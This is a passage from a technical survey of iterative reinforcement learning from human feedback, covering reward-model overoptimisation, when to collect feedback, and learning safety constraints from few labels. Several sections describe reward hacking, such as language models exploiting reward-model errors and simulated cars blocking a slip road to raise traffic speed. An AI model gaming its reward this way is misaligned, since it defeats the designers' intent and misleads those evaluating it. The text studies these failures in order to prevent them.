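Detecting overoptimization requires a second measure of quality, because the reward model's score keeps rising. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher average scores than the second. Both halves came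 from the same group of evaluators, so this test would miss an error that both reward models had learned.

The robot's waiting-room route shows how a second round can help. The reward model, which had learned nothing about near misses, gave the route 8 points and the detour 6.5, but the route's true value was 2. If evaluators now compare the two routes, the reward model predicts that they will choose the waiting room 82% of the time, but with the true rewards they would choose it about 1% of the time. Almost every answer therefore corrects the model. Ten such comparisons reduce the calculated uncertainty about the waiting-room route from 3 to 0.37.

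Training led the policy to the reward model's mistake, so nobody had to guess in advance that near misses would matter. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a similar benefit for language models, where collecting new data allows strategic exploration of possible responses and reduces the problem of responses unlike any in the training data.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of good responses in the data. Later rounds supply more good responses, but these are harder to judge. Their final reward model agreed with people on 74% of test pairs from the original language model and 67% of pairs from the models trained in later rounds.

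New answers from evaluators mainly correct the reward model where it overrates behaviour. If it underrates a good route, the policy avoids that route, so evaluators never see it. Finding such routes still requires exploration, such as the random rewards that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used.

### Early comparisons with a single batch

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their full system with a version that collected all its feedback at the beginning of training. On the simulated robots, both versions received 700 simulated answers per run, with five runs per task. On Atari, the version with only early feedback received 5,000 answers and the full system received 5,500, with three runs per game.

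The one-shot version did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips probably contained few examples of scoring.

They concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training. But their single batch was about as weak as possible, because it came from the start of training, when the policy had learned almost nothing. The methods of Zhan and colleagues and of Kong and Yang first explore the environment thoroughly, and might have found the missing behaviour before asking anyone for feedback. The experiment shows that answers about an untrained policy aren't enough, but it didn't test whether a well-chosen batch would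 be.

Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with human evaluators and a language model of 52 billion parameters. They had three sets of comparisons about helpfulness:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model.
- 52,000 from a system that wrote several responses, usually 16, and showed the one with the highest score from a reward model.
- 22,000 from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the team updated about once a week for five weeks.

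They trained one policy on the first set alone and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each set, keeping the settings and the total number of comparisons the same. People clearly preferred the second policy's responses, so the improvement didn't come from a larger training set.

The mixture took more human work to produce, though. Collecting the second set required a reward model trained on the first, and collecting the third required models trained on the answers available by then, so a total budget of 44,000 comparisons would not have been enough. Bai and colleagues also note that their evaluators probably improved as the project went on, which would make later answers better regardless of what they were about. The comparison also used only one training run for each dataset.

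In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) later ran three rounds with a large reward model as the evaluator. From the second round on, their chatbot beat one trained by direct preference optimisation on a fixed dataset. The iterative chatbot trained on all its past data in each round, so its training set also grew.

### Four rounds with a simulated evaluator

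*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most detailed study of the loop's settings. It trained a small language model, with 410 million parameters, to follow instructions. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one in place of a human evaluator. This model also provided the true score. The reward models trained on its choices had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs.

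Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps in each round and scored it every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on. They ran eight seeds for each version except one, which had four. They also measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms).

After one round, the true score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats away, and ended up below zero. With later rounds, the reward model's scores moved closer to the true ones, and the true scores of policies that restarted from the base model stayed above zero even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every combination of settings.

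| Setting | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used to train the reward model | All rounds pooled | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| | A sample from every round, with the total held constant | Slightly better than the newest answers alone |
| | The newest 1,000 only | Better than a single round, worse than pooling |
| Reward model used for training | Average of all rounds' models | Little gain with small models, close to pooling with larger ones |
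| Where the policy starts | The base model | Most robust |
| | The previous round's policy | Didn't recover from early over-optimisation |
| | A point between the previous round's start and finish | Improved steadily, but didn't rescue the worst runs |

Pooling keeps old answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues dropped them over time in their Atari experiments. With only 1,000 new answers a round, dropping the old ones would discard much of the training data. A reward model trained only on the newest batch would also have few examples of the base model's behaviour, and every policy that restarts from the base model begins with that behaviour.

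Restarting the policy wastes some computation, but it removes faults that a better reward model did not fix. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made their responses less varied, which leaves later training fewer different responses to learn from.

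The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking in rounds. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had trained on 4,000 answers, compared with 1,000 in the first. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that more answers reduce over-optimisation even when they all come in one batch. They didn't train a version on 4,000 answers collected in one batch about the base model's responses, which would have separated the two effects.

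The version that used only the newest answers gives some indirect evidence. Its reward model trained on 1,000 answers in every round, yet the fourth round was clearly better than the first, so the improvement must come at least partly from which responses the answers were about. But this version had only four seeds, and it still needed 4,000 answers in total, because earlier rounds trained the policies that produced the later responses.

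### Oscillation and collapse

Even with unlimited answers, the loop can amplify small differences in what people like. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a simplified version in which a language model chooses among a fixed list of responses to one prompt. They assume the program has the exact share of people who prefer each response to each of the others, so any failure comes from the loop itself, not from scarce or mistaken answers.

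Let $\pi_t(i)$ be the probability that the policy gives response $i$ in round $t$. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta s_t(i)}.$$

Here $s_t(i)$ is the probability that people prefer response $i$ to a randomly drawn alternative. A share $\lambda$ of the alternatives comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The first two factors keep the new policy close to an anchor, which is a fixed reference model when $\alpha = 0$ and the previous round's policy when $\alpha = 1$. A larger $\beta$ makes each update follow people's preferences more strongly.

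Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. The difference between $s_t(A)$ and $s_t(B)$ is always 0.1, so with $\beta = 10$, each round multiplies the odds of A by $e$, or about 2.7. If the policy starts at 50% and the anchor moves with it ($\alpha = 1$), the probability of A rises to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3% over five rounds. Although 40% of people prefer B, the model ends up giving it less than 1% of the time. Chen, He and colleagues call this entropy collapse, because entropy measures how varied the responses are.

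If the anchor is a fixed reference model that gives both responses equally often ($\alpha = 0$), the probability of A stays at 73% however many rounds follow. At the halfway value, $\alpha = 0.5$, it settles at 88%. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding, because restarting from the base model also stops each round from building on the previous round's excesses.

With three responses, the loop may never settle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The policy below starts with a slight bias toward A. It has a fixed anchor that favours no response ($\alpha = 0$), draws all the alternatives from the current policy ($\lambda = 1$) and uses strong updates ($\beta = 18$).

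| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 86% |
| 6 | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| 7 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

When A is common, most responses are compared against A, so C gains because it beats A. B then gains because it beats C, and A gains because it beats B. The swings grow, and after each of rounds 4 to 7 the policy strongly favours one response, even though the three are equally popular overall. Which one it favours depends on when the designer stops.

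For a cycle like this, in which each response beats the next with probability $1/2 + a$, Chen, He and colleagues prove that the balanced policy is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

In the example, $a = 1/6$ and the left side is 3. If only 30% of the alternatives came from the current policy and the rest from an even mix, the left side would be 0.27, and the policy's distance from equal shares would roughly halve each round. They also prove that the loop converges for any set of preferences if $\alpha$ and $\beta\lambda$ are small enough. But when there is a clear favourite, mixing in varied outside data doesn't fully prevent the policy from concentrating on it.

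A test of the theory used HelpSteer, a dataset of human scores for chatbot responses, and turned the scores into preferences among four responses at a time. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta\lambda$ caused wider oscillation on cyclic preferences and less varied policies on the others. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences were cyclic, and these arose partly because the program chose a quality such as helpfulness or correctness at random for each pair. Collapse toward a popular answer therefore seems a more common risk than oscillation, but its size in real training is unclear because the test iterated the formula and didn't train a language model.

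### When retraining makes the reward model worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that fresh answers can sometimes reinforce the reward model's errors when they should correct them. In what the paper calls alignment collapse, the policy exploits these errors, and retraining the reward model on the resulting behaviour strengthens them.

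Their small-scale tests suggest that this is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Such a model can't be accurate everywhere, so fitting one kind of behaviour better may make its predictions worse for another. If the new data comes mostly from a policy that has started to behave badly, the reward model may become less accurate on the good behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

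Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by training on what the policy did. The policy's actions then affect its long-run score in two ways, through the reward they get now and through the change they cause in the next reward model. Standard training ignores the second effect. The remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts an approximation of it back. In the simplest case, the policy trains on

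$$r(y) - \gamma\,\bigl(r(y) - U(y)\bigr)\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2,$$

where $r(y)$ is the predicted reward for behaviour $y$, $U(y)$ is its true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how much training on $y$ would change the reward model's prediction for it. For the waiting-room route, $r$ is 8 and $U$ is 2. If $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5, the route's score falls to 5. The detour's prediction is already right, so it stays at 6.5 and becomes the better choice.

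This version needs the true value of every behaviour it considers, which the designer does not have. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a lookahead version, which estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the prediction for a response has just fallen, the program lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

They tested both on a one-billion-parameter language model over 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. A second language model acted as the evaluator. Afterwards, a third model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA.

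The version with access to the evaluator's preferences won 63% of its comparisons with the standard loop, excluding ties, but it used the evaluator to choose among the eight responses, so it had more feedback than the standard loop. The lookahead version didn't have this extra feedback and won 55% (242 comparisons to 201, with 374 ties). The p-value was 0.029, but the test accounts only for chance differences between questions, and another training run might give a different result.

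The experiment also had no one-shot version, so it doesn't show whether the standard loop did worse than a single batch would have. In the small-scale tests, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples and received five new ones each round, so each answer dropped out within about ten rounds. Pooling answers, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, and using a larger reward model should both make collapse less likely.

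### Asking only when learning stalls

Rounds can come at irregular intervals. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method that queries a person only when the agent seems to need help. SPARQ tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to a goal. It sends a query if progress reverses by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps. After each query it waits before it can send another, and it stops when the budget runs out.

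They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The evaluator was a program that supplied a better action when asked.

| When the robot asked | Final success rate | Share of the query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as many queries as asking at every opportunity, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any time. They report that SPARQ spread its queries more evenly, which would be easier on a human evaluator. They tried only this task and didn't test several seeds, so there is no evidence yet that the timing rule saves any queries compared with asking at random.

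The rule also depends on a trustworthy measure of progress, which the environment supplied in this experiment. If the agent's only measure is a learned reward model, over-optimisation will look like steady progress because the score keeps rising. SPARQ would then request no new feedback when it is needed most. It would also request none while a robot quickly got better at taking a forbidden shortcut.

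### Asking only to repair a written reward

Designers can often write a reward function that is mostly right, and people's answers then need only correct its mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for doing this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward by doing something its designer didn't want.

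The method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction $g$, which starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the corrected reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. Evaluators compare the two trajectories in each pair, and the program refits the correction to all the answers so far.

The hospital robot's written reward gives the shortcut through the forbidden corridor 9 points and the detour 7. If evaluators prefer the detour, the program could raise the detour's reward or lower the shortcut's. The method favours lowering the shortcut's, because written rewards more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training loss keeps the correction close to zero. Both effects weaken over the rounds, so the program can still fix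 other kinds of mistake.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments known for reward hacking. In one, the written reward was the average speed of traffic, and the self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so that other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. The others involved pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. A program generated the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, and each result is an average over three seeds.

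After two updates, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than any alternative in three of the four environments. On the traffic task, they did about as well as a reward model learned from scratch. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four. It did so even with a randomly initialised reference policy, so the reference policy mainly has to provide a useful contrast.

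Learning a reward from scratch was less stable than repairing one. In several environments, performance fluctuated or got worse as more answers came in, because a small change in the reward model could greatly change the policy's behaviour. A designer who can't measure the true return wouldn't know which round's policy to keep. The repaired reward could still be over-optimised, though. In the insulin task, training on the finished reward for much longer eventually made the policy worse.

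Every version that learned from preferences collected them in rounds, so the experiment supports starting from a written reward but does not compare asking in rounds with asking in a single batch. The method's first questions are also about a policy trained on the uncorrected reward, and that policy may behave very badly, which is acceptable on a simulated motorway but not on a real one.

### Rounds and single batches at the same budget

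Direct evidence on how asking in rounds affects return, with the number of answers held equal, comes mainly from Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments. It shows only that rounds do better than an unplanned batch. A fairer test would give a one-shot scheme the same total number of answers and let the agent explore first. It would also help to compare four rounds of 1,000 answers with two rounds of 2,000 in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

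Two results suggest that the second round matters most. Kim and colleagues' guarantee holds with only two rounds. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders for short stories did best from the second round on, although their marking guides improved little after the first.

For a fixed budget, two or three rounds seem a reasonable default if the trained policy is likely to go beyond the behaviour that the first batch covered. The designer should save some queries for later policies and, in each round, retrain the base model on all the answers collected so far. If a simulator lets the agent explore widely before anyone answers, a single batch may work just as well, and evaluators won't have to wait for the next policy.

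## Learning what is unsafe from few labels

Collecting feedback in rounds tends to raise a policy's return, but a hospital that wants to keep a robot out of the surgeons' corridor cares more about how often the robot goes there. The reward for such a task is often easy to write, for example in terms of trip time, and only the safety limit has to come from people. All of their answers can then be used to train a cost model.

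### Why people should teach a limit

The designer could also use people's answers to learn a penalty and subtract it from the reward, but a penalty that works for one task can fail on the next. A penalty of 0.5 per forbidden step makes the robot's 30-step detour slightly better than the shortcut. If building work lengthens the detour to 50 steps, its return falls to 4.5 while the shortcut's stays at 6.0, so the robot goes back to the forbidden corridor. If the designer instead set a limit of 2 forbidden steps per trip, the training algorithm would raise the penalty to about 0.8, and the robot would still take the detour on most trips.

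Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, use a driving simulation to show that constraints can carry over to new situations where penalties fail. The car has to hold a target speed, and rules such as keeping a distance from other cars are encoded as either penalties or constraints. When the task changes to pulling over, the car with penalties fails to pull over because the penalties are too strong for the new reward. When three vehicles block the road, it tries to drive between them to keep its speed. The car with constraints pulls over safely in the first case and stops before the blockage in the second, without retuning.

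Lindner (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people usually want to optimise one objective and only satisfy the others, for example to arrive as early as possible while driving safely.

Knowing the reward also reduces the number of labels needed. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), picks the best safe controller from a fixed list. It assumes that the constraint is a weighted sum of $d$ features and that each answer is a noisy measurement of it. ACOL tries to reduce its uncertainty only about controllers whose safety is still unclear and whose return is higher than that of the best controller already classified as safe. Once people have confirmed that the robot's detour is safe, nobody needs to judge a route with a return below 7. Controllers near the limit need the most answers,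 because halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number required.

Choosing queries based on earlier answers widens the standard confidence intervals by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the factor is about 5 for 25 features. ACOL avoids this by working in rounds and choosing all of a round's queries before any of that round's answers arrive. In synthetic tests, it did about as well as a version that knew the true constraint. ACOL lets unsafe controllers run in the simulator while it learns, and only the controller it finally chooses has to be safe.

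### From a segment's label to a verdict on each step

A robot that learns its own policy has no fixed list of controllers. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the method of Chirra and colleagues, trains neural networks for both the policy and the cost model. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Show the evaluator those that contain enough unfamiliar states.
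3. Split each one into segments. The evaluator labels a segment "unsafe" if any step in it was unsafe.
4. Train the cost model on the labels collected so far.
5. Improve the policy with the Lagrangian method, using the predicted costs.

The fourth step is harder than it looks. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its predicted probability is the product

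$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

The loss is $-\log P$ for a "safe" label and $-\log(1-P)$ for an "unsafe" one. In some of Chirra and colleagues' tasks, a segment is a whole episode of 500 steps. If an untrained network gives every step a 0.5 probability of being safe, $P$ is about $10^{-150}$, so an "unsafe" label has almost no effect on training. If "safe" labels have since raised every step's probability to 0.99999, $P$ is 0.995, and an "unsafe" label produces a gradient at each step about 200 times as large as a "safe" label would. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on this loss, the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

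They replace $1-P$, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, with the product of the $(1-p_t)$, the probability that every step was unsafe. Most unsafe segments also contain safe steps, so this is inaccurate, but it turns both losses into sums over steps. Training then means copying each segment's label onto all of its steps and fitting an ordinary classifier. The new loss, called a surrogate, is never smaller than the original, so making it small makes the original small too.

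An unsafe step always gets the right label, because any segment that contains it is unsafe. A safe step gets a mixture. The estimate that minimises the surrogate is simply the share of a step's appearances that fall in safe segments,

$$p(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

and the cost model marks the step as unsafe if this is below one half. Here are some possible counts for the hospital robot.

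| Location | Times seen in safe segments | Times seen in unsafe segments | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | Safe (right) |
| Forbidden corridor | 0 | 50 | 0 | Unsafe (right) |
| Doorway next to the forbidden corridor | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | Unsafe (wrong) |

The doorway is harmless, but it is counted as unsafe because the robot usually went through it into the forbidden corridor. Errors like this can make a policy's estimated cost higher than its true cost, but never lower, so a policy that meets the limit by the estimate also meets the real one. They also make the robot more cautious than it needs to be. It will take a longer route to avoid the doorway, or stay in the pharmacy if the doorway is the only way out.

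This guarantee requires the labels to cover every state. For an unlabelled state, the formula gives 0/0, and the neural network's estimate may be too low. The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator never misses a violation. If people overlooked a hazard in more than half of the segments that contained it, and saw nothing else wrong in those segments, the cost model would mark the hazard as safe under the counting formula.

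Shorter segments reduce the unnecessary caution, and one-step segments eliminate it. Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments in the tasks with obstacles, where collisions are too brief to locate from a long segment, and in the driving tasks, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been labeled "unsafe". One-step segments require many more labels. On Point Goal, in which a simple robot has to reach a target among obstacles, the evaluator saw 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which required nearly 8 million labels. On Point Circle, in which the same robot circles inside a boundary, about 890 labels were enough, one for each trajectory.

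### Labelling only unfamiliar behaviour

The second step of the loop uses novelty sampling. A state is novel if no similar state appears in the labelled data, and the program sends a trajectory to the evaluator if it contains at least a set number of novel states. To decide which states are similar, the program multiplies the sensor readings by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. States with the same pattern of signs count as similar. The designer doesn't have to set a schedule for querying the evaluator, because fewer trajectories contain enough novel states as the policy stabilizes.

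Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with four schemes that spread a fixed budget over the rounds. Two queried the same number of trajectories in every round, and two queried a decreasing number, proportional to $1/t$ in round $t$. Over ten rounds, the decreasing schedule would put 34% of the queries in the first round, compared with 10% for the uniform one. Within each schedule, one scheme chose trajectories at random and the other chose those with the highest prediction entropy.

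The decreasing schedule did better than the uniform one, and choosing queries by entropy did better than choosing them at random. Novelty sampling did best, with about 1,950 queries compared with 2,000 for the others. The experiment suggests that early labels are more useful than late ones, but its results average only three seeds. It doesn't test collecting all the labels in a single batch, because all five schemes collected them in rounds.

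Novelty sampling doesn't target the labels that would correct the mistake about the doorway. The evaluator has already seen the doorway 100 times, so it isn't novel, and it gets new labels only when a trajectory through it also visits enough unfamiliar places.

### Return and violations with RLSF

The table compares RLSF with two alternatives on four of the tasks where one label covers a whole episode. One is a Lagrangian method that is given the true cost. The other, safe distribution matching, learns from the same kind of label as RLSF but has no cost model. It rewards the policy for resembling safe trajectories and differing from unsafe ones. The violation rate is the share of steps with a violation, measured after training.

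| Task | True cost known: return / violations | RLSF: return / violations | Distribution matching: return / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs, speed limit) | 2,947 / 0.16% | 2,783 / 0.05% | 2,196 / 1.58% |
| Point Circle (boundary) | 45.3 / 0.40% | 36.4 / 1.90% | 36.2 / 11.43% |
| HalfCheetah (runner, speed limit) | 2,787 / 0.42% | 2,113 / 0.06% | 3,032 / 59.4% |
| Blocked Swimmer (boundary) | 22.6 / 3.91% | 16.1 / 0.01% | 87.0 / 92.8% |

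In Blocked Swimmer, the agent is rewarded for swimming to the right but forbidden to go past a certain line. Distribution matching earned more than five times the return of RLSF by spending nearly all its time past the line. On HalfCheetah, it also earned more, by exceeding the speed limit. It would have ranked first on both tasks if the methods were judged only by return.

RLSF reached between 71% and 94% of the return of a method given the true cost. The comparison disadvantages RLSF, because its figures average six seeds while the others come from the best single run. Distribution matching also had more labels, on the order of 10,000 (one for every trajectory), while RLSF used between about 650 and 4,200 on these tasks. A script supplied all the labels. A later section examines which differences could be due to chance.

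On Car Circle, where the cost model's overestimate was larger, Chirra and colleagues raised the return by slightly loosening the cost limit. The safety guarantee still holds only if the limit is raised by no more than the overestimate, which the designer can't calculate in advance.

### Blaming the step that broke the limit

RLSF's cost model scores each step separately. This is a problem if the hospital tolerates two steps inside the edge of the forbidden corridor but not a third, since the third may look exactly like the first two. RLSF also requires a limit on total cost, which people may not be able to express as a number.

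In *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), the evaluator instead labels checkpoints along a trajectory, saying at each one whether the behaviour so far is still acceptable. Once it becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable for the rest of the trajectory. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the trajectory from one step to the next, gives every step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to a checkpoint is the predicted probability that the behaviour is still acceptable there, and training fits this product to the labels. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. For the hospital robot, the network might learn these values.

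| Step in the forbidden corridor | Factor | Probability that the limit still holds | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 |

The third step causes nearly all of the problem. The designer chooses only the share of trajectories that must be acceptable, usually 90% in the experiments. The Lagrangian method then keeps the average total cost below $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, which is stricter than the target requires. If every trip in the example includes two forbidden steps, a third forbidden step may occur on only 1.9% of trips before the average cost reaches 0.105, although the target would allow it on 10%.

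TraCeS trains on the same kind of product that caused problems for RLSF. It keeps training stable by stopping any factor from falling below about 0.0009 and by placing checkpoints every 20 steps on long tasks and every 5 on short ones. The checkpoints matter a great deal on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, where the cost limit was 25, the average cost was 21.3 with checkpoints and 1,000 labelled trajectories, but 50.8 with 5,000 trajectories and a single label at the end of each. On Ant, a four-legged runner, the two versions had almost the same cost.

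Low and colleagues tested 12 simulated tasks with eight seeds each. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, the average cost was below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, but on some tasks the results varied so much between seeds that individual policies must have exceeded it. The figure of 1,000 understates the labelling work because it leaves out the labels used to train the network before the policy started learning, and because a 1,000-step trajectory has 50 checkpoints. A person could skip most of these checkpoints by marking when the behaviour becomes unacceptable, but would then have to keep count of up to 25 unsafe steps.

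When the number of labels wasn't fixed, neither TraCeS nor RLSF was consistently better. On Ant, TraCeS had a higher return (2,885 compared with 2,221) and used about half as many labelled trajectories. Both methods stayed within the cost limit. On Walker2d, RLSF had a higher return (2,798 compared with 2,211) and a far lower cost (0.3 compared with 24.1), but it used almost three times as many labelled trajectories. RLSF was also given the cost limit, while TraCeS was not.

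TraCeS selects trajectories for labeling when their estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labels, selecting trajectories at random instead kept the average cost within the limit on 10 of the 12 tasks. The exceptions were the one-legged Hopper, where the average cost was 31.1 with random selection and 18.0 with uncertainty-based selection, and BallRun, where it was 30.8 and 24.3, respectively.

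Hopper was also the task most affected by wrong labels. Its average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 when 5% of the labels were wrong, and to 49.0 when 20% were wrong. The other three tasks in that test stayed within the limit with up to 10% of labels wrong.

Low and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels, in which a simulated runner had to stay upright for 150 steps. After 100 labelled trajectories per seed, the runner stayed up in 20 of 30 attempts with TraCeS and 15 of 30 with RLSF. Thirty attempts per method are too few to show that either is better.

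### When most trips are safe and a few are terrible

Comparisons can also train a cost model if the evaluator adds a label of safe or unsafe to each trajectory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that such a model can predict every one of the evaluator's answers correctly and still underestimate the danger.

Suppose the limit is an average cost of 2. Eight of the robot's trips cost 1 each, and on the other two it gets stuck in the forbidden corridor, at a cost of 16 each. The average is 4, twice the limit. A Bradley-Terry cost model sets the limit at zero, so it might score the safe trips at −1 and the unsafe ones at +1. These scores classify all ten trips correctly, but they average −0.6, so the Lagrangian method treats the policy as safe. The model can't learn from comparisons or labels that an unsafe trip is 16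 times as bad as a safe one.

Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a margin called a dead zone, so an unsafe trajectory has to score above a value $\delta$, instead of just above zero, to get the same loss as before. If $\delta$ is 4 and the two unsafe trips move from +1 to +5, the average becomes 0.2 and the model correctly predicts that the policy breaks the limit. Another loss term encourages more spread-out cost estimates, which give the policy a clearer signal to learn from.

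PbCRL collects most of its feedback before it trains the policy. In the robot experiments, a script answered 18,000 queries about recorded trajectories and then 2,000 about the policy's behaviour during training. With each new batch, the program also adjusts $\delta$ so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share the evaluator labelled unsafe.

On six tasks with five seeds each, PbCRL's average cost stayed within the limit on every task, while policies trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model exceeded it on five tasks. As with reward models, accuracy on test questions was a poor guide to the resulting policy. On Button, the hardest task, the ordinary model classified slightly more trajectories correctly than PbCRL's (82% compared with 80%), but its policy had a cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40, while PbCRL's had a cost of 37.5.

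In the same experiments, RLSF became cautious when it had to learn from long segments. On Goal, its cost model estimated a cost of 89.5 per episode for a policy whose true cost was 8.2, against a limit of 20. The policy's return was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL. Chirra and colleagues had reached a return of 24.7 on a similar task with a label on every step and a looser limit of 40.

### Labels before training, during training or both

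A single batch of labels can keep violations low if the policy stays close to the labelled behaviour. Haroon and Fleming (2026) demonstrate this in *Certified Safety Curation*, using a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A model trained on comparisons between short segments scores whole trajectories for safety. An evaluator then labels 200 random trajectories as within or over the limit, and these labels determine the minimum score a trajectory needs to enter the training set. The policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories.

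The program aims for 90% confidence that no more than 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe. It starts with a strict cut-off. If 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories score above it, no more than 4 may be unsafe, because 5 could too easily occur by chance even if the true share were above 25%. If the cut-off passes, the program tries lower ones until one fails. The guarantee covers the training set, not how often the policy will break the limit.

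The policies' average cost was within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks. Imitating only the truly safe trajectories also succeeded on 12, but that requires labeling every trajectory. The test reached its confidence target on only four tasks, and on the others the program fell back on a cautious selection without a guarantee. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone kept the policy within the limit on 11 tasks, so the comparisons added little.

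Haroon and Fleming also tried giving more weight to the safe steps within each trajectory. This failed even when they used the exact cost of every step: the average cost on HalfCheetah was 235, against a limit of 20. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a whole sequence of actions, and that weighting the steps separately breaks up the sequence. Identifying which steps were unsafe, as TraCeS does, probably works better when the agent can use that information and try again.

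Labels collected before training seem less reliable once the policy can try new behaviour. The most direct evidence comes from two ablations, which remove one stage of a method and keep the rest. Li and colleagues removed the labels collected during training, and Low and colleagues removed those collected before it. The table shows the average cost of the finished policies.

| Method and task | Cost limit | Labels before training only | Labels during training only | Both |
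|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbCRL, Goal | 20 | 22.7 | not tested | 18.5 |
| PbCRL, Push | 35 | 37.5 | not tested | 34.9 |
| TraCeS, Ant | 25 | not tested | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| TraCeS, HalfCheetah | 25 | not tested | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| TraCeS, AntRun | 25 | not tested | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| TraCeS, CarRun | 25 | not tested | 22.3 | 23.3 |

With only the early labels, PbCRL's policies exceeded the limit on both tasks. Adding labels during training brought them back under it but reduced the return by 6% on Goal and 15% on Push. The difference on Push is smaller than the variation between runs, so Goal is the stronger evidence. PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ during this stage, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that adjustment from that of the new labels. The early labels described trajectories from an agent that had trained on the true cost, so existing records from an ordinary robot might have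 covered the limit less well.

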